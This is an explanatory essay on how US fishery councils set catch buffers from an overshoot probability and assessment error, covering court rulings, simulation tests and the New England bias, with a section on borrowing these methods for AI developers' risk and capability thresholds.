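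The committee also made sigma grow as an assessment gets older, because fish populations drift away from their projected paths. Chantel Wetzel, of the Northwest Fisheries Science Center, estimated how fast. Wetzel projected each stock from the assessment's best estimate, and again from a lower starting point that represented an assessment that had overstated the stock. In both projections, boats took the full catch that the best estimate allowed. The two paths moved apart over time, at a rate that matched an increase in sigma of 7.5 per cent of its starting value per year:

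**σ(t) = σ₀ × (1 + 0.075 × (t − 1))**

Here t is the number of years since the assessment and σ₀ is the starting value. The table shows the cuts for a P* of 0.45.

| Years since assessment | Sigma, data-rich | Cut | Sigma, data-moderate | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.1% | 1.00 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 6.5% | 1.08 | 12.6% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 7.8% | 1.30 | 15.1% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 10.0% | 1.68 | 19.0% |

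Szumylo (2019) points out in *Phased-In Approaches to Changing Harvest Limits* that the old rule kept the cut for a data-rich stock at 4.4 per cent every year. The cut now starts at 6.5 per cent, because new limits normally take effect in the second year after an assessment. The sigma of 0.54 for that second year is also consistent with the default ceiling for widow rockfish in 2027. A full or update assessment restarts the count of years, but adding recent catches to an old assessment does not.

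### Tiers for weaker knowledge

Repeated assessments exist only for well-studied stocks. For the others, the Pacific council multiplies the measured sigma. Since 2019 it has used a sigma of 1.0, double the measured value, for stocks with moderate data, and 2.0, four times the measured value, for those with little more than catch records. These multiples date from 2011 and rest on a consensus that error cannot be smaller where data are scarcer, rather than on measurement. A draft rule for the Caribbean used minimum multiples of 1.5 and 2, according to the Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019).

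Scientists can also move a stock to a weaker tier when they distrust its assessment. In 2019 the Pacific committee gave sardine a sigma of 1.0, partly because estimates of recent recruitment shifted in a consistent pattern as analysts added new data, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *April 2019 SSC Minutes* (2022).

The Gulf of Mexico council has tiers too, but it handles weak data differently. The table gives its default rules as of 2019.

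| What scientists have | Pacific | Gulf of Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment | Sigma of 0.50 from repeated assessments | Error distribution from the assessment itself, with a lower P* for weaker information |
| Less complete assessment | Sigma of 1.0 | Error distribution around a substitute for the OFL, with a P* of 0.30 |
| Catch records only, catches apparently safe | Sigma of 2.0 around an OFL based on past catches | OFL two standard deviations above the average catch, ceiling one standard deviation above it |
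| Catch records only, catches possibly too high | Same as above | OFL equal to the average catch, ceiling at 75% of it |

For its best-studied stocks, the Gulf council relies on the kind of error estimate that the west coast scientists found too small. How much this matters depends on how many sources of error the analysts include in each assessment and how far the lower P* makes up for the ones they leave out.

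The Gulf rule for apparently safe catches sets a higher ceiling when catches vary more from year to year. Gulf Council documents put the chance of exceeding the OFL at 16 per cent, but that figure is based on this yearly variation. Catches can vary because of weather, prices or demand, which are poor evidence of how much fishing the stock can bear. If two fisheries each average 100 tonnes a year, one with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes and the other 40, the steadier fishery gets a ceiling of 110 tonnes and the more erratic one gets 140. The Pacific formula instead lowers the ceiling as the standard deviation grows.

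Many regions use a fixed multiplier of 75 per cent when they have no error distribution. In the Mid-Atlantic, scientists can apply it to the fishing rate that gives the largest sustainable catch. Carmichael reports that managers in Alaska set the ceiling for incidentally caught stocks at 75 per cent of the limit, which they often base on average catches from 1977 to 1995. According to NOAA, New England typically uses 75 per cent even where a model estimates the error.

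A fixed fraction is simple, but it protects least where the assessment is most uncertain. Under the Pacific formula, catching 75 per cent of the OFL carries a 28 per cent chance of overshoot when sigma is 0.5. The chance rises to 39 per cent at a sigma of 1.0 and 44 per cent at 2.0.

### Whether better data pays

Tiers reward fishers for better data with higher catch limits. If a stock has an OFL of 1,000 tonnes and the Pacific council keeps its original P* of 0.45 for data-rich stocks and 0.40 for the others, the ceiling is 602 tonnes with catch records alone, 776 with moderate data and 939 with a full assessment. Alaska's rule is stricter, and managers there generally do not let a fishery develop on a poorly known stock until scientists have collected enough data to move it up a tier. Where managers use 75 per cent regardless of the data, as in New England, fishers do not get this reward.

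The reward assumes that the new assessment leaves the OFL roughly where it was. In the example, a fleet that moves from the lowest tier to the highest loses catch if the OFL falls by more than 36 per cent. With a sigma of 2.0, the chance of such a fall is about 41 per cent. The possible gains are larger than the possible losses, so better data may still raise the catch on average, but a fleet with boats to pay for might reasonably prefer to avoid the risk.

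The first assessment of quillback rockfish off California, in 2021, estimated the stock at 14 per cent of its unfished level (Stierch, *Feds ease fishing restrictions on quillback rockfish as numbers rebound*, 2025). None of the council's advisory bodies had recommended assessing the species that year, and some wanted a full assessment in 2023, according to the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Supplemental CDFW Report 2* (2023). The council instead asked for a quicker, data-moderate assessment in 2021, "with little rationale offered in the record".

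In December 2023 the federal government declared California's quillback rockfish stock overfished, meaning too small, and warned that a rebuilding plan would probably curtail fishing for many species in shallow coastal waters for years (NOAA Fisheries, *Overfished declaration for Quillback Rockfish off California likely to limit fishing*, 2023). Managers closed waters between 120 and 300 feet deep to recreational rockfish anglers off the northern two-thirds of the state (McCrea, *Quillback rollback on the fast-track*). The restrictions affected fishing for many species besides quillback, and these anglers and crews had gained nothing from better knowledge of the stock.

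After the bad news, fishing groups, anglers and agencies rushed to collect data together, and a full assessment in 2025 found the stock healthy. It used surveys by remotely operated underwater vehicles, which had not been available for the earlier assessment (Klein, McKnight and Budrick, *2026 CDFW GTC Report*, 2026). The new estimate for 2024 was 39.6 per cent of the unfished level, just below the 40 per cent target, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *California Quillback Rockfish in 2025* (2025). In its projections, the quillback catch rises from 1.5 tonnes in 2026 to 11.6 in 2027. State and federal managers began easing the wider restrictions in August and September 2025.

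The two estimates differ by a factor of 2.8. One sigma for a data-moderate stock is a factor of 2.7, so an error of this size would not be surprising under the council's assumptions. The comparison is loose because the estimates are of stock size rather than the OFL, and because they are for different years and the stock may have grown in between.

So the incentive did work for quillback, but only after the first assessment had made the lack of knowledge about the stock harmful to fishers. Before 2021, they had little to gain from an assessment and, as it turned out, a lot to lose. Afterwards they had good reason to help, particularly if they believed the estimate was too low. They would have had no such reason to question an assessment that wrongly found plenty of fish. If fishers' support affects which stocks scientists study again, estimates that are too low will tend to get corrected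 sooner than estimates that are too high.

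## Who chooses the overshoot probability, and how

In US fisheries, scientific committees estimate one input of the catch formula, sigma, and the regional councils they advise choose the other, P*. The federal fisheries agency explained this split in 2009, when it issued guidelines for the new annual catch limits. It called the level of scientific uncertainty "a technical matter" and the acceptable risk of overfishing "the policy issue" (quoted in Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council, 2015).

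A council first tells its scientific committee what chance of overfishing, P*, it will accept. The committee combines P* with its estimate of the error and recommends an ABC. The council's annual catch limit cannot exceed that ABC, so a council that wants larger catches has to adopt a higher P* openly.

The scientists' job of estimating the error and the council's job of choosing P* overlap in practice. The Mid-Atlantic committee needed a default error for stocks whose assessments do not provide a credible one, so it reviewed simulation studies, in which the true size of the stock is known. Estimates of current stock size had an average coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by the mean) of 47 per cent, and estimates of the limiting fishing rate had a similar one. Given the correlation the committee reports between the two errors, they combine to about 82 per cent. The committee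 set the default at 100 per cent, a sigma of 0.83, and noted that simulations probably make assessments look too accurate. Some caution therefore enters through sigma, which the scientists set. Councils also adjust P* for the quality of the data, so poor data can count twice, once in sigma and again in P*. As of 2012 the South Atlantic council considered uncertainty and data availability when it set the highest P* for a stock, according to the Fisheries Leadership & Sustainability Forum's *Risk Policy and Managing for Uncertainty Across the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2012).

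The Mid-Atlantic scientists warn that if sigma is wrong, P* is no longer a probability of overfishing, only an ad hoc way to get a buffer.

### A tolerance that falls with the stock

The Mid-Atlantic council ties P* to the size of the stock relative to its target, which is the size that gives the largest sustainable catch. The current numbers come from a 2020 rule, the Federal Register's *Fisheries of the Northeastern United States; Omnibus Framework Adjustment* (2020). P* is 45 per cent for a stock at its target. It falls in a straight line to zero for a stock at a tenth of the target, and rises to 49 per cent for a stock at one and a half times the target or more. If x is the stock as a fraction of its target, then between 0.1 and 1:

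**P* = 0.5 × (x − 0.1)**

The table compares this policy with the one it replaced. The last column applies the catch formula with the committee's default sigma of 0.83.

| Stock as a share of its target | P* before the change | P* now | Cut below the OFL now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150% or more | 40% | 49% | 2% |
| 125% | 40% | 47% | 6% |
| 100% | 40% | 45% | 10% |
| 75% | 28.9% | 32.5% | 31% |
| 50% | 17.8% | 20% | 50% |
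| 25% | 6.7% | 7.5% | 70% |
| 10% or less | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The permitted catch falls faster than the stock because a smaller stock lowers both P* and the OFL, which is roughly proportional to the number of fish. Suppose a stock at its target has an OFL of 1,000 tonnes and a ceiling of 901 tonnes. If the stock halves, the OFL drops to about 500 tonnes and P* to 20 per cent, so the ceiling falls by 72 per cent, to 248 tonnes.

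The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council adopted its first risk policy in 2011. In 2017 it postponed a revision until it had more analysis of the economic effects, according to its *Risk Policy Framework*. Two years later it drafted nine alternatives, compared them in biological and economic simulations, and chose a hybrid of two. It wanted to protect small stocks while getting more economic benefit from large ones. For a stock at 1.5 times its target biomass, the default ceiling rose from 81 to 98 per cent of the overfishing limit, an increase of about a fifth.

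Three members of the public objected to the change, for reasons including the danger of overfishing, the lack of long-term studies and changing ocean temperatures. The agency replied that the change applied only to healthy stocks, such as black sea bass, which was at about double its target, and that the chance of overfishing would stay below 50 per cent. It did not mention that the change also raised the accepted chance of overfishing for stocks below their target, by 3.6 percentage points for a stock at three-quarters of its target.

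The 2020 numbers were still in force in early 2026, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council risk policy*. Depleted stocks under a rebuilding plan have a separate test. The catch must have at least a 50 per cent chance of keeping fishing below the rate that would rebuild the stock on time, and a plan can set a higher minimum, such as 75 per cent. The stricter of the two rules normally applies, with exceptions allowed for Atlantic mackerel and bluefish while those stocks rebuild.

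### The quota with an 18 per cent chance

A federal appeals court set the outer limit on a council's choice of P* in 2000, in a case about summer flounder off the Atlantic coast. The stock was recovering from severe depletion, and the management plan for 1999 required a fishing rate of no more than 0.24. The Mid-Atlantic council's monitoring committee recommended a quota of 14.645 million pounds, which had a 50 per cent chance of meeting that target. The council asked for 20.20 million pounds, which had a 3 per cent chance. The federal agency rejected the council's figure as "unacceptably risk-prone" and rejected the committee's without meaningful explanation. It adopted 18.52 million pounds, which had at most an 18 per cent chance. The agency may have been looking for a middle ground, according to the National Academies' *Science and Its Role in the National Marine Fisheries Service* (2002).

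The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued with others and won on appeal. The law required the agency to "prevent overfishing", and the agency's regulations required a quota that would "assure" the target rate, but neither gave a probability. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Daley*, Chief Judge Edwards (2000) held that the quota therefore needed at least a 50 per cent chance of success. He rejected the idea that the adopted quota, which was more than four times as likely to fail as to succeed, offered a fairly high level of confidence.

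The agency also pointed to a larger mesh size for nets and a request that states reserve part of their quota for fish caught by accident. The court gave these measures no credit because the agency had not analysed how much either would improve the odds, and the states were free to ignore the request.

A 50 per cent standard is convenient for a court because sigma drops out of the catch formula at that probability, so nobody has to settle the size of the error. The other percentages in the case do depend on sigma. If the fishing rate is roughly proportional to the catch, they imply a sigma between about 0.17 and 0.26, which is low compared with the west coast figures. With a sigma of 0.5, the agency's quota would have had a 32 per cent chance of success and the council's 26 per cent. Greater uncertainty would have raised both probabilities, but neither would have reached 50 per cent.

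Federal guidelines now use the same figure. A council may base its policy on an acceptable probability, "at least 50 percent", that a catch equal to the ABC will not cause overfishing, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Excerpt of Section 600.310(f) from the National Standard 1 Guidelines* (2019). In choosing that probability, councils may weigh the economic, social and ecological trade-offs between more and less caution. The court had given economic costs a smaller role, in choosing between plans that conserve fish about equally well.

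The guidelines are advisory, but under the Federal Register's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Annual Catch Limits; National Standard Guidelines* (2009), the government may presume that a plan would not prevent overfishing if the council sets both the ABC and the annual catch limit equal to the OFL without enough analysis to justify it. The widow rockfish ceiling was one tonne below the OFL, which left almost no buffer.

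The court set a 50 per cent chance of avoiding overshoot as a minimum. For healthy, well-studied stocks, the Pacific and Mid-Atlantic councils have stayed near that minimum, accepting a 45 to 49 per cent chance of overshoot.

### What a probability leaves out

The main objection to P* is that it doesn't account for how far the catch exceeds the limit or how much harm results. Susko's thesis, *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach*, tested this by simulating three species under three levels of uncertainty. In the simulations, species whose number of young varies widely from year to year were overfished more often than P* allowed, and the probability of overfishing grew over time. Species with steadier reproduction had more predictable risks but may be less able to recover once depleted. A council that sets the same P* for both kinds of species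 is therefore accepting different risks.

Susko also found that low values of P* gave more variable results. The buffer for a low P* depends on the tail of the error distribution, where scientists have the least evidence. Suppose they use a sigma of 0.36 when the true figure is 0.72. A buffer meant to give a 45 per cent chance of overshoot then gives 47.5 per cent, but one meant to give 5 per cent gives 21 per cent. Choosing a low P* therefore requires a much better estimate of sigma than choosing one near 50 per cent.

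Some councils have tried to account for harm when they choose P*. The Mid-Atlantic council lowers P* for small stocks, which have less room for error. Until 2020 it also capped P* at 35 per cent instead of 40 for species whose biology makes them easy to overfish. It dropped the lower cap because the cap applied only to ocean quahog, a clam, and because stock assessments could account for such vulnerability more directly. New England's council is developing a tool that scores biological, environmental and socioeconomic risks and combines them into one weighted measure of its risk tolerance. Its members planned to settle the weights in June 2026, according to the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *February 2026 Council Meeting Summary* (2026).

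These adjustments probably move P* in the right direction, but they don't establish how far it should move.

### Deriving the probability from costs

Decision theory offers a way to calculate P* from the harm. Suppose a developer has tested a model and believes it has probability p of being past the danger point. Let C1 be the loss from safeguards that turn out to be needless, such as delay and reduced usefulness. Let C2 be the loss from missing a real danger.

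- If the developer applies safeguards, it makes a mistake only if the model is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1.
- If it does not, it makes a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost is p × C2.

Safeguards are worth applying when the second figure is larger than the first, which happens when:

**p > C1 / (C1 + C2)**

The cut-off is 1/20, or 5 per cent, if C2 is 19 times C1, and 50 per cent if they are equal. So a margin rule with no buffer makes sense only for someone who thinks a missed danger is no worse than a needless precaution.

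The formula also gives the cost ratio implied by any choice of P*, which is C2 / C1 = (1 − P*) / P*. The Mid-Atlantic council's P* of 45 per cent for a stock at its target implies that overfishing costs 1.2 times as much as forgoing catch unnecessarily. For a stock at half its target, P* is 20 per cent and the implied ratio is 4. The council did not derive its policy this way, but anyone who finds these ratios implausible has a reason to dispute its choice of P*.

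This also answers part of the objection about severity. Suppose each tonne caught above the limit does the same harm, C2, and each tonne of safe catch forgone loses C1. Adding one more tonne to the ceiling then does harm C2 with probability P* and gains C1 with probability 1 − P*. Managers should stop raising the ceiling when the expected harm equals the expected gain, which gives the same ratio as before. If each further tonne does more harm than the last, a single ratio is not enough. Managers then have to average the harm over all possible overshoots, and they should choose a lower P* where sigma is larger.

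The formula is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, p should reflect everything the developer knows about the model, while the fisheries buffer reflects only the error in the estimate. The two agree if the developer has no other evidence about how close the model is to the limit. Second, C2 may be very large. If needless safeguards cost $50 million and a missed danger costs $50 billion, the cut-off is about 0.1 per cent. A developer who sized a buffer for that probability but used half the true sigma would face an overshoot probability of about 6 per cent.

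The answer also depends on whose losses count. A developer bears most of C1 itself, but much of C2 falls on other people. If a missed danger harms society 19 times as much as needless safeguards do, society's cut-off is 5 per cent. A developer that would bear only a tenth of the harm from a missed danger could correctly calculate its own cut-off as 34 per cent.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

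Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that AI developers start from the harm they are willing to risk. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A developer would use it in three steps:

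1. Define the risk threshold.
2. Map the ways in which a model's capabilities could lead to that harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would pass the threshold unless the developer adds safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform the choice of capability thresholds without determining it, and that developers then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for their decisions. Their reason for both is that risk is so hard to estimate. Part of the difficulty is that companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers and society's weak points.

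A risk threshold limits the chance of harm, while P* is the chance that a model has passed the capability limit. The two differ because a model past the limit will not necessarily cause a disaster. If nearly all the risk comes from models past the limit, P* is the tolerated risk divided by the risk that such a model would create.

*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) suggests numbers for the tolerated risk, taken from a survey of limits that governments and industries set for accidents killing 1,000 people or more. The maximum tolerated frequency ranges from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion a year. The level that regulators regard as broadly acceptable is usually a hundred times lower than the maximum.

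Anthropic, an AI developer, sorts its models into safety levels, with stronger safeguards at each step. Anderson-Samways and colleagues "very tentatively" suggest that the fourth level should begin somewhere in the maximum range and the third at a risk a hundred times lower, both before safeguards. They also want absolute limits rather than relative ones. Anthropic's 2023 policy tentatively set one threshold at the point where the risk of AI misuse equals the risk from other sources, but estimates of that baseline vary, and a company could pick the one that suits it. The research cited in their paper puts the baseline for a biological catastrophe at about one in 100 a year, a hundred times the most permissive limit in the survey.

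To turn these figures into a P*, suppose that releasing a model past the capability limit without safeguards would add a one-in-100 yearly chance of catastrophe. A tolerance of one in 10,000 then gives a P* of 1 per cent, which is strict by fisheries standards but could be workable. A tolerance of one in 10 billion gives a P* of one in 100 million. Nobody could size a buffer for that from test data, because errors so rare would almost never appear. Borrowing a tolerance from other industries therefore leaves most of the decision open.

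Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had nonetheless copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. Shipping regulators tried to, by working out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, using airline revenue as a measure of benefit. This would be hard to repeat for AI, since many of its benefits, such as scientific advances, may not appear in any company's revenue. The cost-ratio formula has the same problem, because forgone benefits are part of C1.

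### Whether developers should choose their own tolerance

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". One reason to agree is that the choice affects people who have no say in a company's decisions. It also requires judgements about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be under uncertainty, and Koessler and colleagues expect society to find it hard to agree on these. Anderson-Samways and colleagues would also not leave the definition to individual companies, but they would accept either a government body or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

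There are practical arguments for letting developers choose, at least for now. They know their models best and can act before a regulator is ready. Regulators would need a lot of expertise to check a company's risk estimates. Developers cannot avoid choosing, since every release accepts some level of risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. They encouraged companies to start experimenting with such limits without waiting for regulators. At that year's Seoul summit, 16 companies had already committed to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors.

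The arguments against letting developers choose the probability are stronger where the possible harm is large. A company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable. Committing to a number in advance helps, but the company still chooses the number. Competition adds to the pressure, because if developers measure the risk they add against what they expect rivals to release, each can justify recklessness by pointing to the others. The risks also add up across developers. If ten developers each accept a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, society faces a yearly chance of about one in 1,000, which no single developer chose.

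The summer flounder case suggests that such worries are realistic even for a public body with a legal duty to conserve fish. The Mid-Atlantic council's technical committee had offered a quota with a 50 per cent chance of success, and the council asked for one with a 3 per cent chance. US fisheries now use a compromise that AI regulators could copy. The law sets an outer limit, the people who know the fishery choose a tolerance within it, and a separate group of scientists estimates the error.

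Having separate scientists may matter as much as the bound. Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. A developer would have the same reason to report a low sigma. If a regulator set P* at 5 per cent and used the catch formula, reporting a sigma of 0.25 instead of 0.5 would shrink the developer's buffer from 56 to 34 per cent of the estimated limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest splitting a risk into stages, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, and giving each stage to a different assessor, so that it would be harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

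## Whether the buffers have prevented overfishing

Catch buffers make overfishing less frequent in computer simulations, and the number of US stocks officially subject to overfishing is at a record low. It is harder to show that the buffers caused this decline, because they were introduced at the same time as compulsory catch limits. Overfishing continued in New England, where assessments repeatedly overestimated the stocks.

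### Testing a rule on simulated fish

Scientists cannot observe the true limit for a real fish stock, so they cannot count how often a control rule has allowed fishing to exceed it. They instead test rules by management strategy evaluation, which simulates a stock, the errors in its assessments and the control rule together over several decades. They know the simulated stock's true limit, so they can count how often fishing exceeds it.

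Wilberg, Wiedenmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Acceptable Biological Catch Harvest Control Rules*, tested rules of the kind that US councils use. Each run went as follows:

1. Simulate a stock and fish it for 30 years, at a light, moderate or heavy rate.
2. Generate catch records and survey results from the true stock, with random errors.
3. Fit an assessment model to these data and estimate the overfishing limit (OFL).
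4. Apply the control rule to get a catch ceiling.
5. Remove exactly that catch from the true stock, then let the remaining fish grow and breed.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for another 35 to 45 years, with a new assessment every two years.
7. Count the years in which the true fishing rate was above the limit.

This is a harder test than the gag simulation of Shertzer and colleagues, which adjusted the catch until the chance of overfishing equalled P*. Here the catch depends on an assessment that may be wrong, so the actual chance of overfishing under a rule can differ from its P*.

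The three simulated species resembled fast-growing butterfish, summer flounder, and spiny dogfish, a slow-growing shark. Wilberg and colleagues combined them with different fishing histories, levels of data quality, and reproduction patterns to create 72 basic scenarios, and ran each one 1,000 times under every rule.

They compared eight rules. One had no buffer, and another set fishing at 75 per cent of the limiting rate. The other six used a P* of 40 per cent and one of three assumed sizes of error, which the catch formula converts to cuts of about 9, 15 and 19 per cent. Three of these also lowered P* when the stock fell below its target, as the Mid-Atlantic council does.

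### Less overfishing, at a cost in early catches

The buffered rules kept the frequency of overfishing below 50 per cent in most scenarios, and the larger buffers often kept it below 30 per cent. The table shows typical results for the species like summer flounder, with poor data and a moderate fishing history. Both buffered rules lower P* for small stocks. Catches are percentages of the largest catch the stock can sustain.

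| Rule | Years with overfishing | Stock relative to its most productive size | Catch in first five years | Catch in last five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 40% | 0.94 | 110% | 77% |
| 9% buffer | 30% | 1.12 | 98% | 83% |
| 15% buffer | 23% | 1.23 | 91% | 85% |

At the start, boats caught 17 per cent less with the 15 per cent buffer than with no buffer, but by the end they caught 10 per cent more. The rule with no buffer led to overfishing in 40 per cent of years, compared with the 50 per cent expected from even odds. The simulated assessments were probably slightly cautious in this scenario, so the buffers do not fully explain the 30 and 23 per cent figures.

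Results also varied widely around the typical case. In some scenarios with poor data and a fixed P*, more than a quarter of the runs had overfishing in over half of their years. Only the rules that lowered P* for small stocks consistently avoided this. In Susko's simulations, overfishing occurred more often than P* allowed in species with erratic reproduction, which is another reason not to read P* as a guaranteed rate.

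Wilberg and colleagues also tested phasing in new catch ceilings by averaging the old ceiling with the new one. This made catches steadier, but when assessments came only every five years and reproduction varied a lot, overfishing occurred in more than half of the years. The widow rockfish decision relied on federal provisions for phasing in cuts, so this result is a reason to keep such phase-in periods short.

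Each extra year between assessments, or between collecting data and acting on them, also lowered typical catches and stock sizes by 1 to 8 per cent and made overfishing more frequent. The effect was about twice as large when the data were poor. Adding the latest survey to an assessment, even without full information on the latest catch, removed most of the effect of the delay.

There are two reasons to think real buffers do worse than these simulated ones. First, the simulated boats caught exactly what the rule allowed. Second, the assessment model used the true values for growth and maturity, and the true average for natural mortality. Real assessments can get all of these wrong, in ways that push every estimate in the same direction. *Accounting for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments Using Management Strategy Evaluation* (McGilliard 2014) describes a test of P* for Alaskan groundfish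 that includes uncertainty about how to set up the assessment model, which P* calculations often ignore.

### Whether caution pays for itself

Wilberg and colleagues found that the more cautious rules gave similar or slightly higher long-term catches, but this result depends partly on how they defined the limit. They used the fishing rate that leaves the average fish 35 per cent of its unfished lifetime egg production, a common US standard. For the slow-growing species, this rate was almost 50 per cent higher than the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch. A buffer therefore raised long-term catches partly by moving fishing closer to the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch. When they used a limit suited to the species, long-term catches were about the same under all the rules.

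The choice of limit also affects the count of failures. Because the standard limit was too high, a simulated fleet could fish the slow-growing species well above its most productive rate without counting as overfishing. The reported frequencies therefore understate overfishing if the most productive rate is treated as the true limit.

"Long term" here means the last five years of each run. Total catches over the whole period were lower under the more cautious rules because boats caught less at the start.

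In *Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management* (2022), Mildenberger and colleagues tested more than 80 control rules on three simulated stocks that had been fished too hard. They compared reducing fishing when the stock falls below a threshold size, as the European rule does, with reducing the catch according to the scientific uncertainty, as the P* rule does. Both methods lowered the risk of overfishing, but they also lowered the expected catch by an amount that depended on the species, the rule and the degree of uncertainty.

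Some combinations of thresholds and buffers gave a better trade-off than other rules. An earlier draft of the paper concluded that the most effective rule uses both a threshold and P*, but the published summary does not identify a single best rule. In both sets of simulations, it helped to respond to the size of the stock as well as to the uncertainty. A buffer for uncertainty alone stays the same percentage of the OFL when a stock is depleted, which is when an error does the most damage.

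### The US record

The number of US stocks on NOAA's overfishing list fell from 23 to 15 in fiscal year 2025, the lowest ever, and no stocks were added (Strout 2026, *Number of stocks on NOAA's overfishing list drops to an all-time low*). The list had grown slightly the year before (NOAA Fisheries, *Status of Stocks 2024*), so a single year's change is weak evidence of a trend.

The eight stocks removed from the list included summer flounder, the subject of the 2000 court case, and South Atlantic gag, the grouper on which Shertzer and colleagues tested their method in 2008. So both were still on the list in 2024, more than a decade after annual catch limits became compulsory.

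Grimm (2026), in *Charting the Course on Recreational Fishing Data*, reports that 96 per cent of US stocks are not subject to overfishing, which leaves 4 per cent that are. The agency tracks 522 stocks or groups of stocks, and the 15 subject to overfishing would be only 3 per cent of that total. The 96 per cent is therefore presumably a share of the stocks whose status is known. If so, the status of roughly 375 stocks is known, and about 150 have unknown status.

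No study seems to separate the buffers' effect on this record from that of the catch limits themselves. US councils introduced both at about the same time, so there is no obvious group of fisheries with limits but no buffers to compare. The catch formula and the simulations still allow a rough judgement of the buffers' effect. Going from no buffer to the Pacific council's 6 per cent lowers the chance of overshoot from 50 to 45 per cent, which prevents one overshoot in ten. In the simulated flounder fishery, a 15 per cent buffer prevented about two in five.

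Neither effect is large enough to explain why only 4 per cent of stocks are on the list. If assessments were unbiased with a sigma of 0.5, boats would have to keep their catch to 42 per cent of the estimated OFL to have only a 4 per cent chance of exceeding the true OFL. Councils set much smaller buffers than that for healthy, well-studied stocks. Much of the explanation is probably that many fleets catch less than they are allowed to, and that councils set some limits low for other reasons, as they did for widow rockfish in 2011.

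The catch limits probably did more than the buffers to prevent overfishing, since a buffer would achieve little if fishers ignored the limit. Before the 2006 law, managers could use looser controls that put no firm ceiling on the total catch. In 2023, catches stayed within the annual limits for about 94 per cent of stocks, according to NOAA Fisheries' *2023 Status of Stocks Report to Congress* (2024).

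The official count also depends on the same kind of estimate whose errors the buffers are supposed to guard against. Federal guidelines let managers identify overfishing by comparing the catch with the OFL, so a stock can be left out of the count because its catch is below an OFL that is far too high. The true number of stocks being overfished could be well above 15, and a later assessment may reveal the overfishing only after years of excessive catches.

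### New England, where the errors leaned one way

Buffers did not stop overfishing among New England's groundfish, which include cod, haddock and several flounders, even though catches stayed within quota. The fisheries scientists John Wiedenmann and Olaf Jensen traced the problem to assessments that repeatedly overestimated the stocks, which led to quotas that were too high.

In November 2026 the federal agency found all four of the region's cod stocks overfished, meaning too small, and two of them also subject to overfishing, according to Headwaters Wire's *US fisheries service finds four Atlantic cod stocks overfished* (2026). The New England council must now prepare rebuilding plans. The findings rest on 2024 assessments with data through 2023, so they reached managers almost three years after the last data, too late to affect the record low for 2025. The findings alone do not show that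 overestimates caused the decline, since changes in the ocean can also harm cod.

New England's usual buffer of 25 per cent is fairly large by US standards, but an assessment that overstates the limit by a third cancels it, because 1.33 × 0.75 = 1. Any larger overestimate makes overshooting the true limit more likely than not.

The catch formula can be extended to include bias. If assessments typically overstate the limit by a fraction b, and managers permit a fraction c of the estimate, the chance of overshoot is:

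**Φ([ln(1 + b) + ln(c)] / σ)**

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. With no bias and no buffer, both logarithms are zero and the chance is one-half. The table applies the formula to New England's usual buffer and to the Pacific council's 6 per cent buffer for data-rich stocks.

| Typical overestimate | 6% buffer, σ = 0.50 | 25% buffer, σ = 0.50 | 25% buffer, σ = 0.25 |
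|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 28% | 12% |
| 25% | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| 33% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 59% | 68% |
| 100% | 90% | 79% | 95% |

The last two columns show why a buffer sized for scatter does not protect against bias. Halving the scatter makes overshoot much rarer when the assessments are unbiased, but more common when the bias is larger than the buffer, because fewer estimates are then low enough by chance to keep the catch safe. Managers might shrink the buffer because the assessments have become more consistent, even when those assessments are consistently too high.

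Biases of this size are realistic enough for scientists to plan for. Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2025), in *Testing strategies for incorporating new information in fisheries management*, set out to find which parts of an assessment can make the OFL 25 per cent too high or too low. If the OFL were 25 per cent too high, the chance of overshoot under the Pacific buffer would be 63 per cent instead of 45.

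Scientists can sometimes see the bias in hindsight, when each new assessment lowers the estimates for earlier years. They call this a retrospective pattern. One response, which Wilberg and colleagues mention as an option under the P* rule, is to assume a larger error for such stocks. That works badly when P* is close to one-half. Suppose a council accepts a 45 per cent chance of overshoot, the true sigma is 0.5, and assessments typically overstate the limit by 50 per cent. With no other change, the council would have to assume a sigma of 3.7 to bring the real chance back to 45 per cent.

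Correcting the estimate first is simpler. With an estimated OFL of 1,000 tonnes and the same 50 per cent overestimate, scientists would divide by 1.5 to get 667 tonnes. A 25 per cent buffer then gives a ceiling of 500 tonnes instead of 750. The correction depends on the bias staying about the same, and scientists learn its size only from later assessments, which may be biased too.

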